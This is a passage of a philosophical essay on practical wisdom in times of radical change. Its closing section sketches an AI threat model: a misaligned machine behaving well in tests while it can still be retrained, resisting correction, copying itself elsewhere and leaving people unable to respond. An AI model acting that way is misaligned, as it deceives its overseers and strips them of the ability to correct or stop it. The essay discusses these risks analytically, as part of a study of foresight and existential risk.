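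Jonas thinks people recognise what is bad much sooner than what is good. One of his examples is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Its citizens are healthy, and a drug keeps them contented, but most readers recoil from their lives. A reader who had assumed that contentment was the point of life may discover that she also values the freedom to be unhappy.

Fear may show people what they value, but not that they are right to value it. Jonas looks for that justification in living nature. As Strachan Donnelley explains in the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, Jonas thinks that every organism, by struggling to stay alive, affirms that its existence is good. His model of responsibility is a parent with a newborn, whose need is itself a demand for care. The baby's need is a persuasive reason to look after a child who exists, but it isn't obviously a reason for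 there to be children in a thousand years, which is what Jonas wants.

Jonas also derives a rule that people should give predictions of disaster priority over predictions of bliss and never gamble with the existence of humanity. But often either choice could lead to disaster, which makes the rule hard to apply. Vallor notes that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, might either prevent or cause the ruin of all worthwhile life, and that nobody knows enough to calculate the odds.

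A government might, for instance, consider spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Its scientists fear that spraying could ruin the monsoon that feeds billions of people, and that not spraying could cause runaway warming. A rule against staking humanity's future forbids both choices. If the government knew that the two disasters would be equally bad, and that spraying carried a 1 per cent risk and not spraying a 3 per cent risk, it could choose to spray. But that choice relies on probabilities, and Jonas wanted a rule for cases in which nobody knows them.

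A defender could say that the rule is meant for gambles on progress, where declining leaves people roughly as they are. It does work better in those cases, since a society can refuse to redesign its children's genes and carry on much as before. People disagree about AI partly because they disagree about whether it is this kind of gamble. Some want to slow it down for fear of losing control of it, while others fear what will happen if a hostile rival builds it first.

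Fear can still help reveal values despite this objection, because the government can learn from both imagined disasters what it would be sorry to lose. But people can also recoil from things that turn out to be harmless. When the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, a year before Jonas's book appeared, the idea of "test-tube babies" horrified many people. Millions of families have since had children this way, and much of the horror seems to have been a reaction to something unfamiliar. During a transformation, when nearly everything is unfamiliar, people would find it especially hard to tell whether something was bad or just strange to them.

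Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists when a disaster fails to arrive, since their warning may have prevented it. That is fair, but when no disaster comes, people need other evidence to tell whether the warning worked or was never needed. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut use of these gases, and the layer has begun to recover. Scientists know the warning was right because they measured the damage and traced it to the gases.

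Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, stresses that Jonas meant fear to be a useful "first word" in the search for the good, not the last. Jonas also thought that people need hope in order to act, and that daring should lead in some periods, though he denied that his own was one of them. Dinneen points out that Jonas defended this emphasis on fear with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the error one is more inclined to make. A civilisation infatuated with progress should therefore lean towards fear. This is sensible, but it makes the heuristics of fear an application of Aristotle's practical wisdom, so on Jonas's own account it is not a distinct kind of wisdom.

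### Did Jonas excuse tyranny?

Jonas doubted that democracies would restrain themselves. In 1972 he complained that governments answer only to present interests, while "the unborn are powerless". In 1979 he discussed the merits of a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". He asked whether a sobered Marxist state could impose austerity better than a capitalist one, and whether leaders might have to deceive the public for its own good, as in Plato's "noble lie".

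Several critics have accused Jonas of being antidemocratic. Kerry Whiteside argued that authoritarian rule follows from Jonas's reasoning, because if most people can't understand the science and won't limit themselves, somebody who does understand it will have to limit them. Marianna Gensabella Furnari called the appeal to a noble lie self-contradictory, because it would impose a responsibility on people that has to come from freedom.

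Dinneen replies that these passages themselves use the heuristics of fear, describing the tyranny so that readers will cut back while they still have a choice. Franzini Tibaldeo also reads the remarks as a provocation, and says Jonas brings up eco-tyranny only as something to avoid in every case. The defence fits Jonas's belief that a prophet of doom speaks in order to be proved wrong. But Jonas also wrote that the solution would come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", which sounds like a plan for when persuasion fails. And if he described one danger mainly for its effect on readers, they may reasonably wonder whether he described the others for the same reason.

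A better objection comes from Jonas's own premises. If ignorance is a reason to restrain engineers, it is at least as good a reason to restrain rulers. A tyrant with the right insights would need the supreme wisdom that Jonas says people lack. He would also be slow to learn of his mistakes, because his subjects would be afraid to tell him. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, the state took grain according to the reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

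### Vallor's case for virtue

*Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* (2018), a review of Vallor's book, reports that she thinks Jonas offers a partial answer. Jonas was mostly concerned with the damage people might do, while Vallor is more concerned that they can't picture the lives they are choosing between, which she calls "acute technosocial opacity". She thinks an ideal rarely moves people unless they can imagine living by it. Plato, Confucius and the Buddha could assume that their pupils' children would face much the same choices as they did, but nobody can safely assume that now.

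Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Vallor finds it easier to foresee new devices than what people will do with them. Ray Bradbury's 1950 story "The Veldt", about a family in an automated house that looks after them, was roughly right about the smart home. But the mother in the story complains that she has too little to do and too much time to think, whereas parents today are often so busy that they answer work messages during dinner.

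Vallor argues that people can't use the main modern theories of ethics to deal with this. A follower of Kant who asks whether she can will a world of constant surveillance would have to know who would control the recordings and how they would use them. A utilitarian, who chooses whatever she expects to produce the most happiness, would need probabilities for more outcomes than anyone can list. Vallor adds that the utilitarian John Stuart Mill relied on centuries of experience of what makes people happy in familiar conditions.

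Vallor's objection is stronger against utilitarians than against Kant. Someone tempted to film her guests secretly can apply Kant's test without predicting what society will be like in 2060. She can ask what would happen if everyone acted on the same principle, and see that guests would stop talking freely, which would defeat her purpose. Jonas complained that Kant's test ignores real consequences, so he and Vallor reject it for nearly opposite reasons.

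Virtue ethics starts from the character a person should develop. In *Technology and the Virtues*, Vallor draws on the Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist traditions, which disagree about a great deal but all hold that people can train their characters through practice. She proposes twelve "technomoral" virtues: honesty, self-control, humility, justice, courage, empathy, care, civility, flexibility, perspective, magnanimity and technomoral wisdom. Technomoral wisdom unites the others and helps a person see how different problems are related.

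A manager considering software to monitor her staff's screens can't know what the supplier will do with the data in ten years. But honesty would lead her to tell the staff, humility to start with a short trial that she could end, and care to ask who would suffer most from it. Vallor compares the virtues to a blind man's cane, which helps him feel his way through a fog that nobody can clear. Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* calls this a modest metaphor, since people have also invented eyeglasses. Better foresight would help the manager too. A cane is also most useful to someone who can walk slowly, and people might not be able to go slowly in a change as fast as the one Vinge describes.

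Vallor says that the technomoral virtues "will not be radically new traits of character" but "new alignments of our existing moral capacities", although her vocabulary suggests a new kind of wisdom. A wise person might still lack these virtues at first. The judge who moved abroad lacked information, which she could look up, but these virtues require habits, which take longer to acquire. If we gave a self-controlled woman from 1950 a smartphone and fully explained how its designers hold people's attention, she might still be scrolling at two in the morning.

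But she lacks self-control with phones rather than wisdom about them. If she is wise, she will notice the problem within a few nights and leave the phone in the kitchen. If she never notices, or keeps making excuses, she was less wise in the ordinary sense than she seemed. People may therefore need new training in old virtues, which could matter a great deal in practice, but that doesn't make technomoral wisdom a distinct kind of wisdom.

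### What the virtues leave open

Vallor can also seem to overstate how new the situation is. Virtues have always depended on the tools people lived with. Punctuality, for instance, could hardly have been much of a virtue before people had clocks. Vallor herself says that moral practices have always been tied to technology, and she points out that the bow let people kill a rival from a safe distance. Her best reply is that the pace has changed, since communities had generations to work out how they should live with clocks but only a few years to do the same for smartphones.

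Vallor expects academics to scoff at the claim that this time is different, and answers that sometimes things really do change. But Michelfelder (2018), in her *Guest editor introduction to the book symposium on Shannon Vallor*, notes that calls for a new ethics of technology, including Jonas's, are coming at ever shorter intervals. Technology may be changing faster, or philosophers may have become quicker to announce a new age. Faster change would be a problem for anyone who wants to train character, because the training takes years and conditions may have changed again by the time it is complete.

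The twelve virtues are also very general. Almost everyone favours honesty, but people disagree about whether it is dishonest to send a grieving friend a letter written by a chatbot, and telling them to be honest won't settle the disagreement. An Aristotelian could also say that flexibility and perspective are part of exercising any virtue well, in which case they already belong to practical wisdom.

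Vallor acknowledges a "bootstrapping problem", which is that people who lack technomoral wisdom are badly placed to see that they need it. She proposes a gradual solution in which families and schools teach more people to want technology that supports good habits, and those habits help them design still better technology. This might work, but bad habits can also reinforce themselves, as when people who use their phones compulsively design phones that encourage compulsive use. *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* adds that some companies will resist because they profit from the habits Vallor wants to change. She does call for institutional support, but good character alone will not persuade people to provide it when doing so is against their interests.

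### Exemplars for a situation nobody has lived through

When definitions of virtue are vague, teachers have usually pointed to people as examples. A boy who can't define courage can still copy a brave aunt. But this works only if people learning together agree on whom to admire, which is harder once families and local communities have scattered. Vallor wants an ethic shared across the world, which would require exemplars that a Confucian in Seoul and an Aristotelian in Chicago both trust. An unprecedented situation also has no exemplars of its own, because nobody has yet lived through it well.

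Aristotle's example of practical wisdom was the Athenian statesman Pericles. When war with Sparta began in 431 BC, Pericles moved the rural population inside the city walls, where the Spartan army could not reach them and Athenian ships could keep them fed. It was a sound plan for the war he expected. The following year, a plague that the city's doctors did not recognise broke out in the crowded city. It killed perhaps a quarter of the population, and Pericles himself died in 429.

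Anyone who copied Pericles' decision in the next epidemic would make things worse. The historian Thucydides is probably a better model. He caught the plague and recovered, and although he did not know its cause, he carefully recorded the symptoms so that people would recognize the disease if it returned. He also noticed that those who had recovered did not catch it fatally a second time, so they could nurse the sick with less fear. An exemplar for unprecedented conditions would have to be someone like him, whose way of handling ignorance others can imitate in quite different circumstances.

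But Thucydides is himself a precedent, and following his example assumes there will be time to watch and take notes. Luck also influences whom people admire. If two generals hesitate for equally good reasons and only one happens to save his city, only that one looks wise.

### Inherited wisdom

The Catholic Church relies on the past even more openly than Vallor does. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. Its title, which means "ancient and new", alludes to Jesus's comparison of a wise scribe to a householder who brings both old and new things out of his store. *Antiqua et Nova* accepts that AI raises new questions but denies that people become wise by accumulating information. It asks for a "wisdom of the heart", which it says nobody can get from machines.

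Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) notes that this was exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. According to Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026), he presents AI as the new industrial revolution and calls on people to "disarm" it by freeing it from military and economic competition. On this view, the present upheaval has a precedent, and the Church has responded to a similar one before.

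*Rerum Novarum* shows that inherited principles can be applied to new conditions. Leo XIII applied old ideas about justice to factory workers, defending fair wages and the right to form associations. But cotton mills had been running for more than a century by then, so several generations of workers had died before he wrote. His successor was much quicker, publishing about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, though even that could be too slow in an intelligence explosion.

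The wisdom offered is mainly about what a person is. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), a report from the United States bishops' conference, quotes the claim that "every person is unique and irreplaceable". Catholic News Herald's *Pope Leo's AI encyclical warns of temptation to build future excluding God* (2026) reports Leo's argument that people must also examine how an AI system is designed and what view of human beings is built into its data. Applying the belief in this way takes technical knowledge that scripture doesn't provide, so church leaders, like the wise judge in a foreign country, are asking people who have it. They have been talking to technology executives for nearly a decade, and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the encyclical's presentation.

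A singularity might make the principle itself harder to defend. If a machine could run a working copy of someone's mind, it would no longer be obvious that the person was unique or irreplaceable. A Catholic could answer that the copy would have no soul, but that answer depends on a faith many people don't share, the same difficulty that stopped Jonas.

The Church's position also shows that a kind of wisdom could be distinct without being new. Thomas Aquinas distinguished wisdom people acquire through their own effort from wisdom given by the Holy Spirit. If he was right, a philosopher could be fully wise in the ordinary sense and still lack the second kind, so the second kind would pass the distinct-kind test. But Aquinas thought people already needed that gift in the thirteenth century, so a believer can accept that there are two kinds of wisdom and still deny that a singularity calls for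 another.

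## Choosing well when one's own values will change

Vallor and Pope Leo both ask people to apply values they already hold to new conditions, but some changes alter the values too. A man who dreads losing his evenings to a baby may find, a year after the birth, that he wouldn't spend them any other way. Knowledge of what is good or important seemed the most secure part of ordinary wisdom, so a change in values could undermine ordinary wisdom more than a failed forecast would.

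In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that such changes defeat the standard theory of rational choice. The theory tells a person to choose the act with the highest expected value. For an act A, this is

EV(A) = Σ P(o | A) × V(o)

where P(o | A) is the probability of an outcome o if she does A, V(o) is the value she places on that outcome, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance of rain, and a walk without an umbrella is worth 10 to her if she stays dry and 0 if she gets soaked. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected value of 6. If carrying it makes the walk worth 7 in any weather, she should take it.

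She can do this calculation because she knows how much she minds getting wet. M-Phi's *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) distinguishes the rule as a requirement of rationality from the rule as advice, and interprets Paul as mainly attacking the advice. A person can follow that advice only if she has access to her own probabilities and values.

Paul thinks people can't know what some experiences are like until they have them. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted recommends it, but a human can't imagine what being a vampire is like, and the change itself may have caused their enthusiasm.

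The example combines two kinds of change that *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (2021) distinguishes. An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person what something is like, and so lets her imagine states she couldn't imagine before. A personally transformative experience changes a core belief, value or practice. Tasting a durian for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative. Becoming a parent is often both, and many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they had, a preference they could not have formed beforehand.

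More information would help a chooser who merely doesn't know V, but if V changes, she has two sets of values and could know everything about both without knowing which to use. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Transformative Experience* quotes Paul calling the problem "doubly serious" when V is both unknown and changing, because someone who doesn't know what an experience is like also doesn't know how it will change her preferences.

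Paul's own solution is that people should ask whether they want to discover what parenthood is like and who they would become, instead of estimating how good it will be. Curiosity is a real reason for doing things, but people can't use it to rank two unfamiliar lives that would each reveal something. It is also a poor basis for changing a whole society, since the curious would be deciding for everyone else.

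### Asking people who have already changed

One reply to Paul is that uncertainty about one's future values is no harder to handle than uncertainty about the weather. Suppose a woman is considering a radical enhancement of her mind and questions people who have had it. Seven in ten rate their new lives at 9, and the rest rate theirs at −2. If she expects to react as they did, the enhancement has an expected value of 5.7. She rates her present life at 5, so she should go ahead.

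Paul denies that testimony can do this. *Transformative Decision* explains her view that the chooser faces an "epistemic wall" that imagination, testimony and scientific investigation cannot get through. But testimony can be evidence of how much people value an experience without conveying what it is like. A patient can learn that most people are glad they had an operation without being able to imagine life after it. Paul also objects that someone who lets statistics about strangers decide whether she has a child is no longer choosing for herself. That objection is fair if she consults nothing else, but most people would also consult their own hopes.

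Testimony helps much less with the second problem. The enhanced people base their ratings on their new values, so they can tell the woman what she will probably think afterwards, but not whether she should defer to that opinion now. Those who fared worst may also be unable to answer her questions, and the first person to have the enhancement has nobody to ask.

*Rational transformative decision-making* suggests that a person's experience with earlier transformations she wanted can guide her decision about a new one. This might help someone who has already emigrated and is thinking of having a child. But it is extrapolation, and enhancing one's mind may have little in common with emigrating.

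### Learning to care about something new

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), thinks people usually work their way into new values over years, and that Paul is wrong to imagine a single decision, with the old values before it and the new ones after. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she suspects classical music has something in it she can't yet hear. If asked why she is listening to a symphony, she can't honestly say that she loves it. She might mention the grade, but that wouldn't explain why she keeps listening after the exam.

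Callard calls the student's real reason "proleptic", meaning it anticipates a value she hasn't fully grasped. The student knows her present reason is inadequate, and she expects a better one to replace it. Ambitious people, by contrast, already understand what they want. Someone who studies music only to impress her employer, for example, can succeed without changing what she cares about.

This makes becoming a parent somewhat less mysterious. A couple may spend years looking after nieces, talking to friends and imagining a child of their own, so their values have begun to change before the birth. The idea helps less with sudden changes. The music student can test her suspicion a little at a time and give up if it proves wrong, but a woman who wakes from surgery with an enhanced mind has had no chance to do this.

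Callard's account also needs a way to tell good aspirations from bad ones. A recruit to a cult may feel that its members understand something he doesn't, and study hard until he sees it too. Music is worth loving and the cult's teachings aren't, but neither the music student nor the recruit can be sure at the start that their pursuit is worthwhile. Both need advice from people who know them and have nothing to gain. Seeking such advice is ordinary wisdom, and so is most of the process Callard describes. Aristotle already thought that people become just by doing just acts, as when a child shares her toys under protest before she sees the point of sharing.

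### Giving each self a weight

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) addresses the conflict between a person's present and future values. Pettigrew had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he had seen friends' values change when they became parents. One of his fictional characters, Aneri, must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, but police work allows so little self-direction that it would frustrate her as she is now. She also knows that joining the police would probably make her value conformity more. If it did, police work would suit her later self slightly better than conservation suits her now.

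Pettigrew's answer in the blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* is to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. His University of Bristol project page compares this to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels. The usual method there is a weighted average, which he also uses for his selves.

Suppose that the enhancement is worth 2 to the woman's present self and 9 to her later self. If she stays as she is, her values won't change, so staying is worth 5 to her both now and later. Let w be the weight on her present self, and 1 − w the weight on her later self. Then

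V(enhancement) = 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

V(staying) = 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5

The enhancement scores higher if 9 − 7w is greater than 5, so w, the weight of her present self, must be below 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, the enhancement scores 5.5 against 5. If her present self has a weight of 0.8, it scores only 3.4.

The sum assumes that both selves use the same scale. If the enhanced self simply gives higher ratings, so that its 9 equals the present self's 4.5, enhancement scores lower than staying at every weight. The sum also leaves out how the enhanced self would rate staying. If it would rate staying at 1, and its rating counts even if it never comes to exist, staying is worth only 1 + 4w, and enhancement scores higher whenever w is below 8/11, or about 0.73.

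### What could fix the weights

Two of Pettigrew's other examples count against giving all the weight to either the present or the future self. Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a high-speed theme park when he is ninety. He would love it today but probably won't then, so he would be foolish to consider only his present tastes. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will probably be glad she didn't wait, because she will love that particular child so much, but that is a poor reason to conceive now.

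Between these extremes, one could weight each self by how long it lasts. But if the woman's surgery is a month away and she expects to live for forty years afterwards, her present self would get a weight of about 0.002, and nearly any change would be justified if her later self was pleased with it. Derek Parfit suggested that people may reasonably care less about future selves with weaker psychological connections to them. This would give the present self more relative weight, but the more deeply a change transformed someone, the less its result would count.

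A third possibility is to trust the later self more if it reached its values by reflection than if a surgeon or an advertiser installed them. This seems sensible, but the woman has to decide what counts as good reflection, and her two selves may disagree about that too. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* notes that they may have different higher-order preferences (preferences about what to prefer). If her present self favours a w of 0.8 and her enhanced self would favour 0.1, each can do Pettigrew's sum correctly and conclude that its own view was right.

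So the method organises the decision but doesn't supply the judgement needed to make it. A wise person might never have heard of weighted averages, just as she might not know how to open an emergency airway. But she would know that she may change her mind, and that her later self will have to live with her choice.

### From one person to a society

Pettigrew's weighted average of selves can easily be extended to a weighted average of people, since he borrowed the method from groups. But the moral position is different, because the woman who accepts the enhancement suffers from her own mistake, while a society that transforms itself may harm people who voted against the change or had not yet been born.

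Supporters of a change could also override the present population's preferences by creating enough people who agree with them. For example, a million people might rate a change at 2 and the status quo at 5, while the change would lead to nine million people who rated it at 9. If everyone counts equally, w is 0.1 and the change scores 8.3, above the 5 that the present population gives the status quo.

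They could also design the later values. In a paper on nudges, which are ways of steering people without forcing them, Pettigrew discusses a worry that Paul raised with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A common test counts a nudge as legitimate if people approve of it afterwards, but they may approve only because the nudge changed their values. The conditioning in *Brave New World* would pass this test, since the citizens are content. Pettigrew's average gives some weight to people's values before the change, but their later values can outweigh them. If a drug raised the later rating in the first example from 9 to 10, the threshold for w would rise from 4/7 to 5/8, so making the drug more pleasing would also make it easier to justify.

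### The Crow after the buffalo

Unlike most of these choosers, the Crow, or Apsáalooke, of what is now Montana could not decline to change. *Radical Hope* (2006), by the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear, is about Plenty Coups, the chief who led them when the buffalo disappeared and they moved to a reservation. In the late 1920s, Plenty Coups told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman. He said that when the buffalo went away "the hearts of my people fell to the ground", and then, "After this nothing happened."

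Lear looks for a more literal meaning in Plenty Coups's words, though Plenty Coups may have been describing depression. Crow life was organised around hunting and war. A warrior won the highest honour by counting coups, for instance by planting a stick in the ground in front of an enemy and defending it to the death. The stick marked a boundary, which the nomadic Crow needed to protect their hunting grounds. Once intertribal war ended, a man could still plant a stick in the ground, but nothing he did could count as a coup. On Lear's reading, nothing happened because the Crow had lost the standards by which an event could matter.

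Charles Taylor, reviewing the book for The New York Review of Books, explains why readers may find this hard to understand. If someone abolished professional football, a star player would suffer badly, but he could still be a husband, a churchgoer or a businessman. A Crow warrior had no separate career to fall back on, and it was unclear what being a father meant if he couldn't teach his son to fight. One Crow woman said, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

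Baker (2008), in *Vulnerabilities of Morality*, notes that Lear still allows for the most familiar kinds of practical reasoning. A Crow on the reservation could work out how to find food or shelter, or whether to send a child to the white people's school, but the Crow no longer had a conception of the good life that anyone could live by. This is nearly the reverse of what the three kinds of knowledge behind wisdom suggested, since people kept some of their strategies but lost much of their sense of what the strategies were for.

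In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, Dreyfus (2009) objects that Lear wavers between a way of life becoming impossible and its becoming unintelligible. A man whose wife dies can't have his marriage back but still understands why he wants it, whereas a man who falls out of love may no longer understand what he saw in his wife. In Paul's formula, the first man has lost an option while V stays the same, and the second has a different V.

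Plenty Coups seems closer to the first. He told Linderman that he could tell many more stories of war and horse-stealing, and in 1921 he left his coup-stick at the burial of the Unknown Soldier, which would have been an odd tribute if he no longer saw the point of fighting. Lear answers in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) that he means practical intelligibility, which people overlook when they treat the question as theoretical. An old warrior might understand exactly what counting coups had been and still be unable to use it to decide how to spend the day.

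### The chickadee

When Plenty Coups was nine, he went into the wilderness to seek a vision. He dreamed that a storm knocked down every tree in a forest except one, where a chickadee lived. In *The Chickadee Dream*, Shuvera recounts that Yellow-Bear, the wisest of the elders, took this to mean that white people would take over the country and the buffalo would disappear. Tribes that had fought white people had "all been beaten, wiped out", but the Crow might keep their lands by listening as the chickadee listens. The chickadee is physically weak but has a strong mind, and it learns from others.

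Lear calls the hope he finds in this dream radical because it aims at "a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand what it is". An ordinary hope, such as a farmer's hope for rain, has a definite object. The Crow could hope to survive as Crow without knowing what a good Crow life would then be.

The Crow also needed a different idea of courage. Philosophers call a concept "thick" when it is tied to particular practices, as Crow courage was to standing by a planted stick. Lear argues that Plenty Coups had to develop a thinner concept, which no longer depended on battle but still required steadiness in the face of risk. Courage then meant looking honestly at what was happening and acting well without being sure what the good was. It still fits Aristotle's account of courage as a mean between two failings, since a person can be too frightened to look or can lash out because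 it feels better than waiting.

The policy that followed was wary and practical. The Crow fought alongside the United States against the Sioux and other rivals, which Plenty Coups said was the only course that "might save our beautiful country for us". Later he urged young people to attend university and led delegations to Washington to defend Crow land.

Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to say whether Sitting Bull or Plenty Coups was right, although he wants to show that Plenty Coups's hope was legitimate. Taylor goes further and thinks the book shows that Plenty Coups was "more rooted in reality". The comparison is not entirely fair to Sitting Bull, because an alliance offered the Crow protection that it did not offer the Sioux. Smallpox and cholera had weakened the Crow, and the Sioux were pressing into their territory.

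The Crow's success was also relative. An 1851 treaty recognised more than 30 million acres as Crow land, and today's reservation covers a little over 2 million. The Crow survived and kept part of their country, but nobody knows how much of that they owed to radical hope and how much to having been useful allies.

### What Plenty Coups meant

Historians have reason to be careful with the four words that Lear relies on so heavily. Toole points out in *Negotiating Evidence* that Plenty Coups spoke to Linderman through a translator, only a few years before he died. Shuvera quotes the rest of the passage, in which Plenty Coups tells Linderman, "you know that part of my life as well as I do." Plenty Coups may have seen no need to describe the reservation years to someone who had been there.

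A great deal did happen in those years. In 1884, about 900 Crow moved to the Little Bighorn River and Pryor Creek, according to a Kirkus Reviews summary of Frederick Hoxie's history of the Crow. A government agent proposed the move, but Crow leaders headed by Plenty Coups decided the details. People who organise a migration are still acting for reasons, even if those reasons no longer belong to a life they admire.

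This would not have troubled Lear much. In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he says he doesn't know what Plenty Coups really meant, and that he was asking what Plenty Coups might have meant if Plenty Coups was telling the truth about something important. The book is therefore more a philosopher's account of a possible collapse than a record of the actual one. A teacher who used it in a graduate history seminar recalled in Leiter Reports (2025) that the class debated whether it was history, anthropology or something else.

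In the same interview, Lear describes how Crow readers responded. When he spoke at Little Bighorn College, tribal elders asked who his people were. He said he was Jewish, and they wanted to know how the Jews had survived for so long. Years later, the Crow curator Nina Sanders put together an exhibition on her people at Chicago's Field Museum, after a year of arguing over how to do it. A tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear took this as the revival he had been trying to understand. He was not a neutral witness, since he had helped bring about the exhibition and was a friend of many of the people involved.

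### Is radical hope a distinct wisdom?

A Crow elder might have settled quarrels wisely for forty years, then given up once the buffalo had gone because he saw no life worth living. It seems harsh to say that such an elder had never been fully wise. If he was fully wise, he still lacked something that Plenty Coups had, so radical hope might pass the distinct-kind test.

But it would also have to be wisdom, and hope can be foolish. A gambler may hope for a good he can't describe while he loses his house. Taylor distinguishes Plenty Coups's dream from wishful thinking by its lucidity, which means responding to the situation instead of to one's wishes. He is less certain than Lear that such hope can last without faith in God, in history or in human resilience. Perhaps the elder lacked that faith, or was exhausted by grief. Neither would make him less wise or show that Plenty Coups had a second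 kind of wisdom.

The lucid part of Plenty Coups's response came largely from Crow tradition. The chickadee already stood for learning from others, and Yellow-Bear based his advice on what had happened to tribes that fought. Atahualpa had not heard of any such precedent. Thinning the concept of courage resembles equity, since both involve working out what the old rule was for. Planting a stick had protected Crow country, and sending lawyers to Washington served the same purpose.

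A defender of distinct wisdom could rightly reply that nobody could have deduced the decision to go to law school from a bird. Taylor agrees that there is no formula for such a response except empty ones like "find a novel solution from within your own traditions". But the lack of a formula doesn't show that a distinct kind of wisdom is needed. Laws don't contain their own exceptions either, and Aristotle still counted equity, which deals with those exceptions, as a sort of justice. Taylor also thinks that studying many such cases makes people more likely to find something relevant to a new one, and the elders who questioned Lear about the Jews seem to have thought so too.

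Sherman (2009), in *The Fate of a Warrior Culture*, likewise asks how a leader might exemplify good living on the brink of cultural death. She calls such a leader a *phronimos*, Aristotle's term for a person with practical wisdom. Drawing on Wittgenstein, she also asks what it means for a nation to "go on" when it has lost the concepts it lived by. Wittgenstein's pupil, asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, can defend a surprising next step by saying that he is following the rule as he understands it. It is just as hard to tell from the past alone whether Crow farmers were continuing Crow life or starting a different one.

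That leaves radical hope without a clear measure of success. If people can't say beforehand what they are hoping for, their descendants may say that almost any outcome fulfilled the hope, much as Deborah would be glad of whichever child she had. Lear believed that Plenty Coups would have recognised the exhibition as a coup if he had lived to see it. Lear may be right, but Plenty Coups might instead have thought that his people had forgotten what a coup was.

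The chickadee's method also depends on having enough time to learn and being able to understand what others know. Plenty Coups had about 25 years between his dream and the loss of the buffalo, and the people he wanted the Crow to learn from were human, so Crow students could master the same law as the government's lawyers. People overtaken by a superintelligence might have much less time and might not be able to understand what it knew.

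## Acting when mistakes cannot be corrected

Plenty Coups had decades to watch how other tribes fared and adjust what the Crow did. People have usually coped with new conditions in similar ways, by trying something, or letting others try it, and then correcting the mistakes. This doesn't take much foresight, as long as a society's mistakes leave it able to try again.

### What learning from mistakes requires

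In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. Engineers guessed at the cause, made some changes and let the aircraft return to service. About two weeks after flights resumed, a second Comet broke up, and this time the British government grounded them. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure inside until the metal cracked from fatigue, and manufacturers everywhere learned to design against it.

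The crashes killed everyone on board, but the people who build and regulate aircraft survived to study them. The evidence came while only a few Comets were flying, and the government could ground them. Learning from experience generally requires errors the learner can survive, feedback that comes in time, and the power to respond. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expert intuition determine whether there is a lesson to learn, but people may learn even a clear lesson only when they can no longer use it.

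People have often had to manage without one of these conditions. Asbestos causes cancers that usually appear decades after someone breathes it in, so builders kept using it long after the harm had begun. In 1859 a landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria released about two dozen rabbits to hunt. Farmers soon knew this was a mistake, but they still have not got rid of the rabbits after a century and a half of using fences, poison and viruses.

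Superintelligent machines might remove all three conditions at once. The first serious failure could kill everyone or leave people permanently powerless. Feedback might fail because a machine whose goals differed from its makers' would have a reason to behave well while they could still retrain it, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of what it would do later. People might lose the power to respond because the machine resisted them or copied itself elsewhere. Even without a hostile machine, they could lose that power by depending on AI so heavily that switching it off would be as disruptive as switching off the electricity.

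Nobody has built a machine that could defeat humanity, but the possibility is worth examining because people relying on ordinary wisdom would have the least relevant experience to draw on.

### A single chance

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom explained why trial and error doesn't work for existential risks, which he defines as those that threaten to end intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its potential. People formed their attitudes to danger by dealing with repeated disasters such as droughts, epidemics and wars, which always left survivors who could learn from them. Apart from the impact of a large asteroid or comet, he thinks humanity probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century. He concludes that people can't wait to learn from an existential disaster, so they need the foresight to recognise new threats and the willingness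 to make sacrifices to prevent them before any damage has occurred.

Wise people already make this switch on a small scale. Someone who tries a new restaurant without much thought will ask many questions before having a kidney removed. But the surgeon has removed hundreds of kidneys, and nearly every irreversible choice that people make well is one others have made before. Bostrom's cases are hard because the choice is both irreversible and new. He also shows only that one way of coping fails, while premise (5) requires another way that works. The record of forecasters gives little reason to expect foresight to work reliably.

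Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply the argument to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, though *Book Review*, a largely sympathetic account, adds that they are referring to superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques. They distinguish the time before any machine could kill everyone if it tried from the time after. Engineers have to develop and test their methods in the first period, but those methods must work on the first try in the second.

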